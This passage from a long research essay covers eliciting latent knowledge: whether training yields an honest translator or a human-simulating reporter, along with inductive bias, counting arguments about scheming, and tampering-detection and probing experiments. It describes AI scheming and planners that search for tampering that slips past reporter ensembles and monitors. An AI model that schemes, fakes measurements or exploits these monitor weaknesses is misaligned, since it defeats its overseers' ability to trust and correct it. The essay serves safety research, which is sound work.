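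The volume account could separate the translator from the simulator if it held for their answers to all scenes, including those with undetected tampering. It would then make predictions similar to those of a complexity penalty. If a is 1 and the bound is tight, a translator whose answers take 20 fewer bits to describe than the simulator's is about a million times as likely. Once a larger predictor makes the translator's description 20 bits longer than the simulator's, the simulator is about a million times as likely. The counterexample to penalised training would therefore also apply to unpenalised training, and developers couldn't remove the bias by changing λ.

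One way to test this is to measure the volumes directly. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates how likely random parameters are to land near a given trained network, and applies the method to a language model with 31 million parameters. It defines "near" in two ways: either the loss on a dataset must stay low, or the outputs must stay close to those of the trained network. The second definition would be better for comparing reporters, provided that the outputs were compared on scenes that included tampering, because under the first a simulator could count as near the translator.

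### Learning coefficients

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more exact account of how volume affects learning. It considers how much the region around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near the solution whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a slowly changing factor,

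V(ε) ≈ constant × εᶜ

The exponent c is the solution's *local learning coefficient*. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) explains it as the number of extra bits needed to specify a parameter setting twice as close to the minimum loss.

In a model with two parameters and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region with a loss below ε is a disc with area πε. Halving ε halves the area, so specifying the smaller region takes one more bit, and c is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, the second parameter has no effect, and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then takes half a bit, so c is 1/2. A low c means that many changes to the parameters leave the loss almost unchanged.

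The theory applies to *Bayesian learning*, which assigns every parameter setting a probability based on how likely it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. With n training examples, a setting loses most of its probability once its average loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum. The probability of the region around a solution is therefore roughly proportional to V(1/n), which is proportional to n⁻ᶜ. If solutions A and B have equal loss, then

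probability of A / probability of B ≈ constant × n^(c_B − c_A)

Suppose A has a coefficient of 3, B has a coefficient of 5, and the constant is 1. With 1,000 examples, A is a million times as probable as B. With 10,000, it is 100 million times as probable. The preference grows as the developers collect more data, even though none of the data distinguish the two solutions.

This advantage can disappear if the losses differ even slightly, because a difference in average loss changes the ratio exponentially in the number of examples, n. Let A be a translator and B a simulator, and suppose that a few training labels repeat human mistakes, so that the translator's average loss is 0.01 higher. The ratio becomes n²e^(−0.01n). If the error rate stays the same as the dataset grows, the translator is about 3,700 times as probable with 100 examples and 45 times as probable with 1,000, but with 10,000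 the simulator is more probable by a factor of about 10³⁵.

The numbers are invented, and the theory doesn't determine which reporter has the lower coefficient. A coefficient differs from a description length because it also depends on the architecture and the training data. The formula is accurate only for large n, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) points out that the probabilities assigned before training can matter a great deal when there is little data. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which applies the theory to learning computer programs, calls the learning coefficient a starting point and predicts that smaller terms will matter too. That caution is relevant to reporters because a translator and a simulator are both better described as programs than as smooth curves.

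### Why gradient descent may differ

Developers train networks with SGD, which starts at one parameter setting and moves downhill in small steps, rather than with Bayesian learning, which would weigh every possible setting. SGD may reach a human simulator first and stop there, even if direct translators take up far more of parameter space.

One argument for treating SGD like Bayesian learning involves *Langevin dynamics*, which is gradient descent with random noise added to each step. Given enough time, it visits each region of parameter space in proportion to that region's probability under the Bayesian posterior. SGD is noisy too, because each batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would match Langevin dynamics if this noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points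 in parameter space, but it generally isn't. With a squared-error loss, for instance, the noise vanishes at any solution that fits every example exactly, because every batch then has a gradient of zero. SGD would stay at such a solution for ever, whereas Langevin dynamics would eventually leave it.

Mingard and colleagues (2020) warn that arguments from Langevin dynamics may hold only over prohibitively long periods. They prefer a comparison with evolution, in which a search often finds common structures first just because they are common. In their experiments, they usually stopped training as soon as the network made no errors, so it had little time to move between solutions.

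Recent theory gives some support to the idea that noise leads to low coefficients. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds that Langevin dynamics is drawn towards more degenerate solutions, which have more freedom to vary, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them. But this result is about Langevin dynamics, not ordinary SGD. Singular learning theory is also exact only for Bayesian learning, according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians.

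The coefficient can still be measured in networks trained by SGD. Researchers have seen it jump during training as new internal structure forms. Wang and Murfet found that reweighting the training data according to the theory could change which of two perfectly fitting algorithms a small network learned. They take this as further evidence that SGD follows the Bayesian preference, but call the correspondence a hypothesis, not a theorem.

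### When a network ignores a useful feature

The linear reporter in the earlier example gave some weight to both features, but non-linear networks can rely more heavily on one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments on artificial data in which several features each predict the label perfectly. The researchers ranked the features by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. In one dataset, a classifier needed only one piece for one of the features. It needed four for each of the other features, because the two classes alternated over five regions.

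After training, the researchers scrambled the features to see which ones the network used. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced performance from 1.0 (perfect) to 0.5 (chance), while scrambling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0. The networks therefore relied entirely on the simplest feature. This happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and adding more complex features made no difference.

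If the same happened in a reporter, it would learn whichever of translation and simulation was simpler, instead of combining them as a safeguard, and might contain no trace of the other. The experiments don't show which is simpler, because they depend on features whose simplicity the researchers could set in advance. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier studies used partly artificial data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies a definition and establishes the effect for networks with one hidden layer, but these are very different from a reporter attached to a large predictor.

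### Architecture and pretraining

What counts as simple also depends on the network. In the experiments by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, the spread of the initial weights had a large effect with tanh activations but hardly any with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. On two standard image datasets, tanh networks with more layers or a wider spread of initial weights generalised worse, and random sampling showed that the wider spread made complex functions more likely. The architecture can also improve a network's bias. In the 2020 experiments, adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the most accurate function under both training and random sampling.

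Developers can thus change the implicit bias without adding a penalty. But the researchers could see which design gave the right answers more often, and the SmartVault's owner can't do that in scenes where the two reporters disagree.

A reporter that shares the predictor's parameters starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest that much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces, in addition to the simplicity bias present at initialisation. The volume of a function under random initialisation may therefore be a poor guide to what the reporter learns. A simulator that reuses the predictor's model of people might need only a small change to the weights, but a translator might too if the predictor represents the diamond in a form that is easy to read.

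In the two-feature example, the result of training can depend heavily on the initial weights. If they are (1, 0), the reporter starts by using only the feature that records the diamond's presence. Its output on the training input (1, 5) is 1. With a squared-error loss and a target of 1, the loss is already zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights and the reporter stays correct on (1, −5). If the initial weights are (0, 0.2), the output on the training input is also 1, so the weights again never change and the reporter keeps following the footage.

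With the logistic loss, a reporter that starts as the direct translator doesn't stay one. An output of 1 still leaves a loss of about 0.31, so every step adds a multiple of (1, 5) to the weights. When the loss has fallen to about 0.12, the weights are roughly (1.04, 0.21) and the output on (1, −5) reaches zero. After that, the reporter answers according to the footage. Throughout training, it classifies every training example correctly and its training loss keeps falling.

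## Arguments over whether training can be relied on to find the translator

No theorem about implicit bias covers a reporter attached to a large predictor, so the dispute over what ordinary training would produce rests on less formal arguments. In 2021, before the longer report, Christiano named the two outcomes. A model with the *intended policy* uses everything it knows to answer as well as it can. Suppose a trading system buys a stock because it has inferred that executives have been in talks for a month and therefore expects a merger. If it had the intended policy and someone asked what was going on, it would mention both the merger and the talks.

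A model with the *instrumental policy* answers well only because good answers get a low loss. Predicting what a human would say is one way to get a low loss, but there are others. If developers scored answers by some other method, a model could learn to score well on it, and its answers could be wrong wherever the method can't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Why translation might come naturally

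After seven years of talking about alignment with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that many of the optimists among them expected to find some way of getting sufficiently smart models to report their beliefs honestly. The predictor already represents the facts, and "answer as well as you can" seems a simpler rule than "predict what a human would say". Christiano and colleagues also found this plausible at first sight. The predictor has to understand the scene anyway, so putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

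One reader of the 2021 report defended the optimists' intuition with a thought experiment that leaves out the predictor. In it, developers train a model on questions that people can answer, and every label is correct. The model has to learn to reason its way to the answers, perhaps exactly as people do. But it doesn't need to represent them as people's answers, because that extra step would never change the result. The step becomes useful only if the labels contain human mistakes.

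However, the same reader concluded that a model that reasons exactly as people do will make the same mistakes, whether or not it aims to predict them, and argued that what matters about a reporter is its structure, not its aim. A reporter that looks things up in a superhuman predictor might be able to answer questions much harder than those it trained on, but one that works everything out for itself won't.

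Comparing the two rules as English sentences is also misleading. "Answer as well as you can" is short, but a reporter that follows it by translating needs the whole dictionary of human concepts, whose length has no known limit.

The predictor may not represent the facts in a form that is easy to translate. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. These principles still have consequences for individuals, and the AI should be good at predicting what they say. Its predictions of speech might then be easier to extract from the AI than the facts that people want to ask about. Christiano and colleagues similarly worry that as language models become harder to understand, it may become less clear whether they use words to explain their own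 beliefs or to predict what a human would say.

### Labels that come from people

Pessimists argue from the fact that humans produce the labels. Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels" for this reason. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, who seemed tentatively optimistic about this problem for the machine learning of the time but expected it to make training fail for sufficiently powerful AI. He argued that the best possible classifier of the labels would always involve modelling the person who gave them.

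If the person labelling the training data never makes a mistake, a classifier that does not model her fits the data just as well. Yudkowsky's argument then needs a further premise, for example that powerful learners tend to find the process that produced their data. Christiano and colleagues consider versions of the argument with this kind of premise and point out that the premise turns it into an argument about inductive bias.

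Even if every label is correct, a true answer can have many wordings, and a model that has to reproduce the labeller's exact words must learn how she chooses them. A reader raised this point with Christiano, who agreed that developers would have to do something clever to make the intended policy the best one on the training data. He suggested penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative.

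### How many errors a penalty can offset

Labellers' errors favour the simulator only if they are systematic. If a labeller sometimes presses the wrong button at random, neither the simulator nor the translator can predict when. But if she always mistakes a certain kind of glass for diamond, the simulator makes the same mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator, which answers correctly.

Let ε be the proportion of labels with mistakes that the simulator copies, and let ℓ be the extra loss the translator gets on each of them. If the reporters do equally well on all the other labels, then L(T) − L(S) = εℓ. Writing R_T and R_S for the two penalties, the difference in the full objective is

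J(T) − J(S) = εℓ − λ(R_S − R_T)

The translator has the lower total when this is negative, which means that

λ(R_S − R_T) > εℓ

For example, suppose R_T = 40, R_S = 60 and λ = 0.001, so the left side is 0.02. If each wrong answer has a loss of 1, the translator has the lower total as long as fewer than 2 per cent of the labels are copied errors. At 1 per cent, its total is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 and the simulator's is 0.06. At 3 per cent, the translator's total rises to 0.07 while the simulator's stays at 0.06.

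The limit also depends on how heavily the loss penalises confident answers that disagree with the label. With a logarithmic loss, a translator that gives the true answer a probability of 99.9 per cent gets a loss of −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, when the label is wrong, which lowers the limit from 2 per cent to 0.29 per cent.

If R_S is greater than R_T, training will favour the translator when the error rate is low enough. This is why Christiano and colleagues give label errors a lower priority than inductive bias. They argue that any training strategy that favours an honest reporter with perfect data will also tolerate a small amount of imperfection, and that nobody can tell how much until such a strategy exists. They also see many promising ways to reduce errors.

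The margin may be very small, though, and it can shrink as the predictor grows. Suppose developers minimise the bits needed to describe the reporter plus the bits needed to correct its answers to match the labels. If each error in the labels adds 10 bits to the translator's total, the translator loses its advantage once there is one error for every 10 bits by which the simulator's description is longer. The table applies this to the invented example for the complexity penalty, in which the simulator takes 100 million bits to describe.

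| Variables in the predictor's net | Extra length of the simulator (bits) | Copied errors the translator can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 89 million | 8.9 million |
| 89 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 89.999 billion | 1,000 | 100 |
| 90 billion or more | None | None |

With this penalty, the margin is a number of errors rather than a percentage, so it doesn't grow with the dataset. If one label in 10,000 is a copied error, a billion labels contain 100,000 of them. With 89 billion variables, 100,000 errors is already the limit, although the penalty itself still favours the translator.

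### Reducing the errors

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to bring the error rate within the margin. The first is a more forgiving loss, similar to Christiano's reply about wording. For each answer A, the developers generate an alternative A′. Answer A gets a loss of 1 if a human judges it unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. An honest answer is then penalised only when the human is confidently wrong.

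This doesn't work as well for probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, an answer that gave this a 10 per cent chance isn't clearly worse than one that gave it 90 per cent, because unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues don't think this is a fundamental obstacle, because the reporter can answer about one possible outcome at a time and developers can estimate probabilities by drawing many samples from the predictor.

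Another AI could act as a critic, pointing out how the human's judgement might be mistaken. The human may often be unsure and give no label, but this does no harm as long as enough confident labels remain. Christiano and colleagues expect the critic's job to be fairly easy for an AI that can predict both what will happen and what the human will think. But they acknowledge that a sophisticated critic might make a human doubt anything. They hope methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, would prevent this.

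Developers could also train the reporter on fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough, the error rate only has to be well below one in 10,000. At one in 10,000, the chance of a dataset without errors is about 37 per cent, and at one in 100,000 it is about 90 per cent. But one obvious way to learn from fewer examples is to share parameters with the predictor, which may favour simulation. Christiano and colleagues also expect the hardest cases to involve a complex translator, which may take a lot of data to learn.

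With a billion examples, the error rate would have to be around one in a billion. They think this is achievable with enough care and paranoia, but perhaps too expensive for every label. Instead, the developers could look for the few labels that determine which reporter training finds. They would take scenes in which the two reporters disagree and use the gradients of the loss to estimate which training examples most influence the answers. They could then discard these examples or relabel them more carefully. They wouldn't need to know the right answers in the disputed scenes to do this.

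Removing errors works best when a few errors counteract a bias that already favours the translator. If the bias favours the simulator, the simulator will still have the lower total loss even after every error is removed.

### Other reporters that fit the labels

The inequality compares only two reporters, and there may be a way to copy the labellers' mistakes that takes fewer bits than simulating a whole human. Suppose that all the mistakes involve the glass that looks like diamond. A translator could have an extra rule that labels this glass "diamond". If the rule takes 10,000 bits and saves 10 bits for each error, the altered translator beats the plain one after 1,000 errors. In the first row of the table, the simulator needs 8.9 million errors. The altered translator still reports a photograph over the lens, but if a thief replaces the diamond with the glass, it reports that the diamond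 is there.

Other reporters might reason from the footage with concepts that humans don't use. The reader who proposed the thought experiment considers the human simulator only one of the reporters that reason from the footage. Some of these could answer a few questions that humans can't, but he doesn't expect them to get far beyond the training questions, because a reporter that answers fewer questions is probably easier to learn.

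A reporter can also translate some facts and simulate others. Suppose a question about the diamond's location takes 1 unit of computation time to answer by translation and 5 by simulation, while a question about tampering takes 8 by translation and 2 by simulation. For one question of each kind, the full translator uses 9 units and the full simulator uses 7. A reporter that translates the location and simulates the answer about tampering uses 3, so a penalty on computation time favours it over both the full translator and the full simulator.

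After an undetected theft, this mixed reporter reports that the diamond is gone and that nobody has tampered with the camera, although the footage shows a diamond. A human who noticed the contradiction would know that something was wrong. This makes the mixed reporter safer than a pure simulator, but only because one of the facts it translates happens to be important. A reporter that translated the room's temperature and simulated everything about the diamond would not reveal the theft.

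A complexity penalty is less favourable to mixtures, because they need parts of both the dictionary and the human's model. A mixture can still have a lower penalty than either pure reporter if the questions it answers by simulation need only a small part of that model.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a predictor that is itself a learner. While working on a scene, it might train a small model to simulate the scene's objects more quickly. This inner model could hold knowledge that the outer reporter has no fixed way to translate, so the outer reporter would have to train an inner reporter. The easiest way to match the labels might be to train the inner reporter to answer as a human would. They call an outer reporter that does this a "meta-human-simulator", and ask why a model whose only goal was a low training loss would elicit the inner knowledge honestly.

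### Counting the solutions

One argument that training will probably find a bad reporter is that many reporters fit the training data but few translate correctly. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of this argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X.

Suppose the labels leave 100 yes-or-no questions unsettled. There are about 10³⁰ ways to answer them, and only one is correct throughout. If each were equally likely, training would almost never produce a translator or a human simulator, since each gives just one of the 10³⁰ sets of answers. Nearly all the other sets follow no pattern, so we would expect random answers outside the training set, which neither side of the dispute expects.

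Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make a similar objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They criticise an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training as part of a plan to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses the argument that schemers outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well in training, because a schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal, while other models need fairly specific goals.

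Belrose and Pope apply the same counting argument to ordinary learning. In the experiment they use, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. By this reasoning, the network should fail on new sums, but networks do generalise on this task. Larger networks should also do worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalise better.

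Training could reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to fit the training set but fail on other data. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. They were often close in parameter space to the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent on the test set.

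Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possible outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If "it happens" and "it doesn't happen" are the only two, everything has a 50 per cent chance. The same problem arises with reporters, because counting sets of answers, programs or parameter settings could each give a different probability.

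### What the objection leaves open

The objection shows that we can't infer how likely training is to find a bad reporter from how many bad reporters there are. But the evidence for the objection comes mostly from networks that succeed on ordinary test questions. A simulator answers those questions as well as a translator does, so the success of deep learning is evidence that training avoids memorisation, but not that it avoids simulation.

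Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that an AI has a precise inner goal behind its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly every small black dot is a fly, natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at black dots. Belrose and Pope reply that this doesn't matter, because evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

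That reply is weaker for the SmartVault. The translator and the simulator give different answers, so the difference between them doesn't depend on inner goals. If the reporter is a simulator, the planner's search for good reports also favours exactly the scenes where simulation gives the wrong answer. The frog would be in a similar position if something in its pond were making black dots to feed it.

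One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that networks avoid overfitting today because researchers worked hard to find techniques that prevent it, and that it was reasonable to expect overfitting before they found them. On this view, alignment researchers are still at that earlier stage. Another reader agreed that the strict counting argument is very weak because it gives every goal equal probability.

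Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. The second reader considered this stronger than the strict version but still weak evidence. Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said he expects experiments to be the most promising source of evidence.

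The hazy version is more reasonable to apply to reporters. It means that anyone who wants to rely on a translator should give a reason to expect one, though it can't show that a human simulator is likely.

Selecting reporters by rarity also fails as a way to find the translator. An entrant to the 2022 contest proposed training many reporters, giving them random inputs, and choosing those that behaved unusually, assuming that translators are rarer than simulators. Another participant replied that the human simulator has exponentially many variants, each of which may be more likely than the translator. The unusual reporters could then all be such variants. The entrant agreed and called the idea an interesting dead end.

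### Simplicity arguments from the debate about scheming

Christiano and colleagues see a close connection between eliciting latent knowledge and preventing deception by an AI with goals of its own. Both require a regulariser that prefers an honest policy to another policy with the same loss. But arguments about which policy is simpler in one problem don't always apply to the other.

Carlsmith discusses the argument that a schemer can have a very simple goal, since almost any goal would give it a reason to behave well in training, whereas fewer goals would count as the intended one. A human simulator doesn't have the same flexibility. It has to give a particular human's answers, so it needs a model of her or a way to use the predictor's model of her. The argument applies better to a reporter that plans how to get a low loss for the sake of some other goal.

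Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous. If a simple model is one with a short description in a language that gives the most likely models the shortest descriptions, then "simpler" only means "more likely", and intuitions about simplicity are no guide to which models are simpler in this sense. This criticism applies equally to the optimists' claim that honest answering is the simpler rule.

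They also suggest that known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it has left training. It isn't clear whether this bias would favour the translator or the simulator, because a translator's answers can change as abruptly as a simulator's. The same problem arises with Marks's continuity check.

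They also suggest that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of reasoning hard to learn. This could make it harder to learn a simulator that has to work backwards from the footage through many steps, but it could equally make it harder to learn a translator that has to get from atoms to diamonds through many layers of concepts.

### Training many reporters

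Christiano and colleagues describe two kinds of optimist among the people they have talked to. Some expect honest reporting to be easy even for very intelligent AIs. Others expect it to become a problem eventually, but hope to find a better solution using weaker AIs whose work humans can check in pieces. The first group needs training to go well in practice, and the second needs it to go well until that solution is found, but neither needs a method that works for every possible predictor.

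Developers can still learn from a counterexample what to watch. For instance, if a penalty fails when the direct translator becomes longer than the human simulator, they can try to measure how fast translators grow with the size of the predictor.

To cope with a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues propose training an *ensemble* of reporters and ruling out an action if even one of them reports tampering. The developers would vary the reporters' penalties, architectures, optimisers and training data. For the data, they would use labellers who are likely to make different mistakes, a small set of extremely careful labels for some reporters, and deliberately hard questions for others. They would also withhold some of this data from the predictor, so that it couldn't determine with certainty what the human evaluators were able to notice.

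Under this rule, one report of tampering outweighs any number of reports that nothing is wrong, because the main way a reporter fails is by giving the answer a human would believe. If a human would see nothing wrong and one reporter still reports tampering, it has probably found something in the predictor that the others missed. The developers can also try a risky penalty, because one that accidentally favours simulation adds a useless reporter but doesn't prevent the others from reporting tampering.

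This reasoning fails if training rewards reporters for raising alarms, or for differing from one another. A reporter might then describe tampering whether or not the predictor represented any. Reporters that choose their answers at random would also raise false alarms. If each of ten reporters independently does so in 1 per cent of safe scenes, the ensemble rejects about 10 per cent of them, and with a hundred reporters it rejects about 63 per cent.

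The benefit of an ensemble depends on whether its members fail for different reasons. Suppose each reporter has a 20 per cent chance of being a translator. If the chances are independent, ten reporters include at least one translator 89 per cent of the time. But suppose half of possible predictors are so hard to translate that every method fails, and each reporter has an independent 40 per cent chance with the other half. Each reporter's overall chance is still 20 per cent, but the ensemble now includes a translator only about 50 per cent of the time, and adding more reporters hardly helps.

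The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to giving each reporter a random subset of the activations is one such case. In a worst-case analysis, the breaker can choose a predictor that defeats all the methods at once.

The planner's search makes shared weaknesses more dangerous. Suppose an ensemble has no full translator, and each of its ten reporters independently misses a random 10 per cent of tampering plans. Only one tampering plan in 10 billion would get past all ten. But if the planner considers a trillion such plans, about a hundred would get past all ten, and a search for plans that raise no alarm will tend to find them. One reporter that translates correctly in every scene would remove this problem, because no tampering plan could get past it.

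Christiano and colleagues think their practical methods might plausibly work when the only difficulty is matching a predictor's concepts with human ones. They expect the methods would almost certainly fail for large models that learn to do their own optimisation. They regard the ensemble as important partly because they don't know how far to trust experiments on existing models. Without it, they would probably recommend a much more conservative approach.

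## Experiments on learning the truth or the labeller's belief

Experimenters can tell whether training has produced a direct translator or a human simulator if they know the truth in cases where the labeller would be wrong, which the SmartVault's owner does not. They train the reporter on cases where the truth and the labeller's belief agree, hold back the rest, and use the correct answers for those held-back cases only to score the reporter.

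These experiments are limited because they test truths that an experimenter can write down, which are already in human terms. The model that represents these truths is also usually a language model trained on human writing, so its concepts may be close to human ones, which would make translation short and quick. The counterexamples to the complexity and computation penalties involve predictors for which translation is long and slow. A method that finds the truth in these experiments could therefore still fail with such a predictor, but failure in the experiments is a clearer warning because the conditions favour translation.

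### Faked measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) came closest to building the SmartVault. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short Python program that puts a diamond in a vault and then lets a protector and a robber act on it. The program ends with three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still get three positive readings, for instance by leaving an equally hard rock and rewriting the functions that report shine and printed contents.

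The predictor is a language model with 350 million parameters, trained to predict the readings. The 5,000 trusted programs use only simple actions, which never give three positive readings without a diamond. The 20,000 untrusted programs also use harder actions, and in 10 per cent of them all three readings are positive even though the diamond is gone. A reporter trained on the trusted programs could learn to answer either "Is the diamond there?" or "Will all the readings be positive?". The answer to the second question is what someone who trusted the instruments would believe about the diamond.

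The researchers compared real successes with fakes, using only cases where every reading was positive. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that the reporter gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real success than to a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A second dataset consists of stories in which an AI must make a certain profit but may deceive the auditor instead. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, did worse than guessing on these stories when trained only on the trusted examples, which are easy cases with correct labels. They tended to rate faked successes above real ones, so they had learned the wrong rule even though the labels were correct.

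The better methods also used the untrusted examples. One of them trained a probe to recognise scenes where the measurements disagree, because failed tampering often fools some sensors and not others. This probe did best on the stories, but it fell far short of a probe trained on the right answers, which was almost perfect. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper contradicts itself about how close they came to a probe trained on the right answers.

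The methods did less well on the other two datasets. Two of the probes beat the baselines on the first, where the task is to tell whether a text meets a condition, based on edits that the condition should trigger. No method beat the baselines on the second, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes all its tests is correct. The model predicted individual test results poorly there, with an AUROC of 0.77, so it may not have represented whether the program was correct.

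The diamond programs match the two-reporter problem closely, but the better methods were tested under easier conditions than the owner faces. A planner that never failed at tampering would leave no disagreeing measurements to learn from. Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so no planner was searching for tampering that the probe would miss. In the stories, the "truth" is GPT-4's own answer about whether the AI made its profit, so a language model could certainly express it.

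### Reward models and familiar text

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of differences between training and test data. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets for *reward models*, which judge which of two responses follows an instruction better.

Some test sets were just very different from the training data, and the models did well on these. After training on Python programming problems, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B chose the better answer to 84 per cent of US history questions. Other test sets separated instruction-following from things that usually accompany it. A model trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions preferred plainly disobedient responses if the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions.

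The researchers compared the trained model with a rule that picks the response that is easier for the original language model to predict. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of the test examples, but judged instruction-following correctly on only 66 per cent. The researchers suggest that features common in the original training text may be easier to learn from, but they consider their evidence for this weak.

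They then made a benchmark from 15 of the hardest pairs. It measures how much a training method improves on the easy-to-predict rule, as a share of what the model can achieve:

improvement = (S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy on the test set after training on the other set, Z is the accuracy of the easy-to-predict rule, and T is the best accuracy the model reaches when trained on examples like those in the test set. A method that always reached T would score 48 per cent. The best method, which classifies a response using the average difference between the activations for good and bad responses, scored 12 per cent. On six of the 15 pairs, its accuracy was about the same as guessing or worse. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 4 per cent, although it was more accurate than the best method when training and test examples came from the same source.

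Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, did better on test sets that merely differed from the training data, but on average they did not improve on those designed to expose the wrong rule.

This matches the two-reporter problem less closely, because the reward model doesn't report on a separate predictor and the competing rule is closer to "sounds like ordinary text" than to "is what the labeller believes". Clymer and colleagues also point out that a model could do well on every task by imitating human judgement. A human simulator could therefore pass the benchmark, so a failure is more informative than a success would be.

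### Models trained to make mistakes

When a reporter gives a wrong answer, the model it reads from may never have had the right one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made this less likely by training their models on the right answers. They describe their aim as similar to Roger and colleagues', and they made the first of the Alice-and-Bob models that EleutherAI later used to test anomaly detectors.

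The experiments used eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on 12 datasets separately. In the fine-tuning data, Alice's prompts are followed by correct answers, while the answers to Bob's contain systematic mistakes. For example, Bob thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is greater than zero, and he accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high.

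The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts, where the truth and the model's output are the same. A probe could fit these labels by finding what is true or by finding what the model is about to say. The two differ on Bob's prompts. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, so it had mostly found the truth.

A harder test simulated the situation of developers who can label only simple cases. The researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained to predict Bob's own labels scored 0.53, and probes trained with the right answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores.

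The layer a probe read from strongly affected what it learned. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on Alice's prompts as one on the best layer. Developers can apply this rule without labels for the disputed cases. The rule resembles the stronger computation penalty, which penalises a reporter more for using values that the predictor computes later. The experiment is some evidence for the idea behind that penalty, although it did not penalise the probes for computation.

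These results are encouraging, but the probes had little chance to become human simulators. A linear probe can only add up activations, so it can't compute what a labeller would believe unless the model has already done so. A probe trained on Bob's labels failed to follow the model's output on Alice's prompts, which suggests that the model represents Bob's rule even when it isn't using it. The labels determined whether a probe found Alice's rule or Bob's. A reporter with more computing power could learn to simulate the labeller even if the model didn't.

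Mallen and colleagues also detected Bob's answers with an anomaly detector, whose AUROC was about 0.95. EleutherAI's 2025 study weakened this finding, because it found no detector that worked on every model and task. *MechELK* (2026) includes Mallen and colleagues' models among its benchmarks for reading hidden knowledge.

### Answering questions about activations

A reporter for the SmartVault has to answer any question in ordinary language, whereas a linear probe answers only one. Researchers have since trained language models to answer such questions from another model's activations. Pan and colleagues introduced this task in 2024 as LatentQA. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on more varied data and tested them on target models unlike those used in training.

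An *activation oracle* receives a question preceded by some placeholder words. At each placeholder, the researchers add a vector v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The added vector has the same length as h, so the oracle learns from the direction of v, not its size. The oracle and the target start as the same model. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026), they share all weights except two small added sets.

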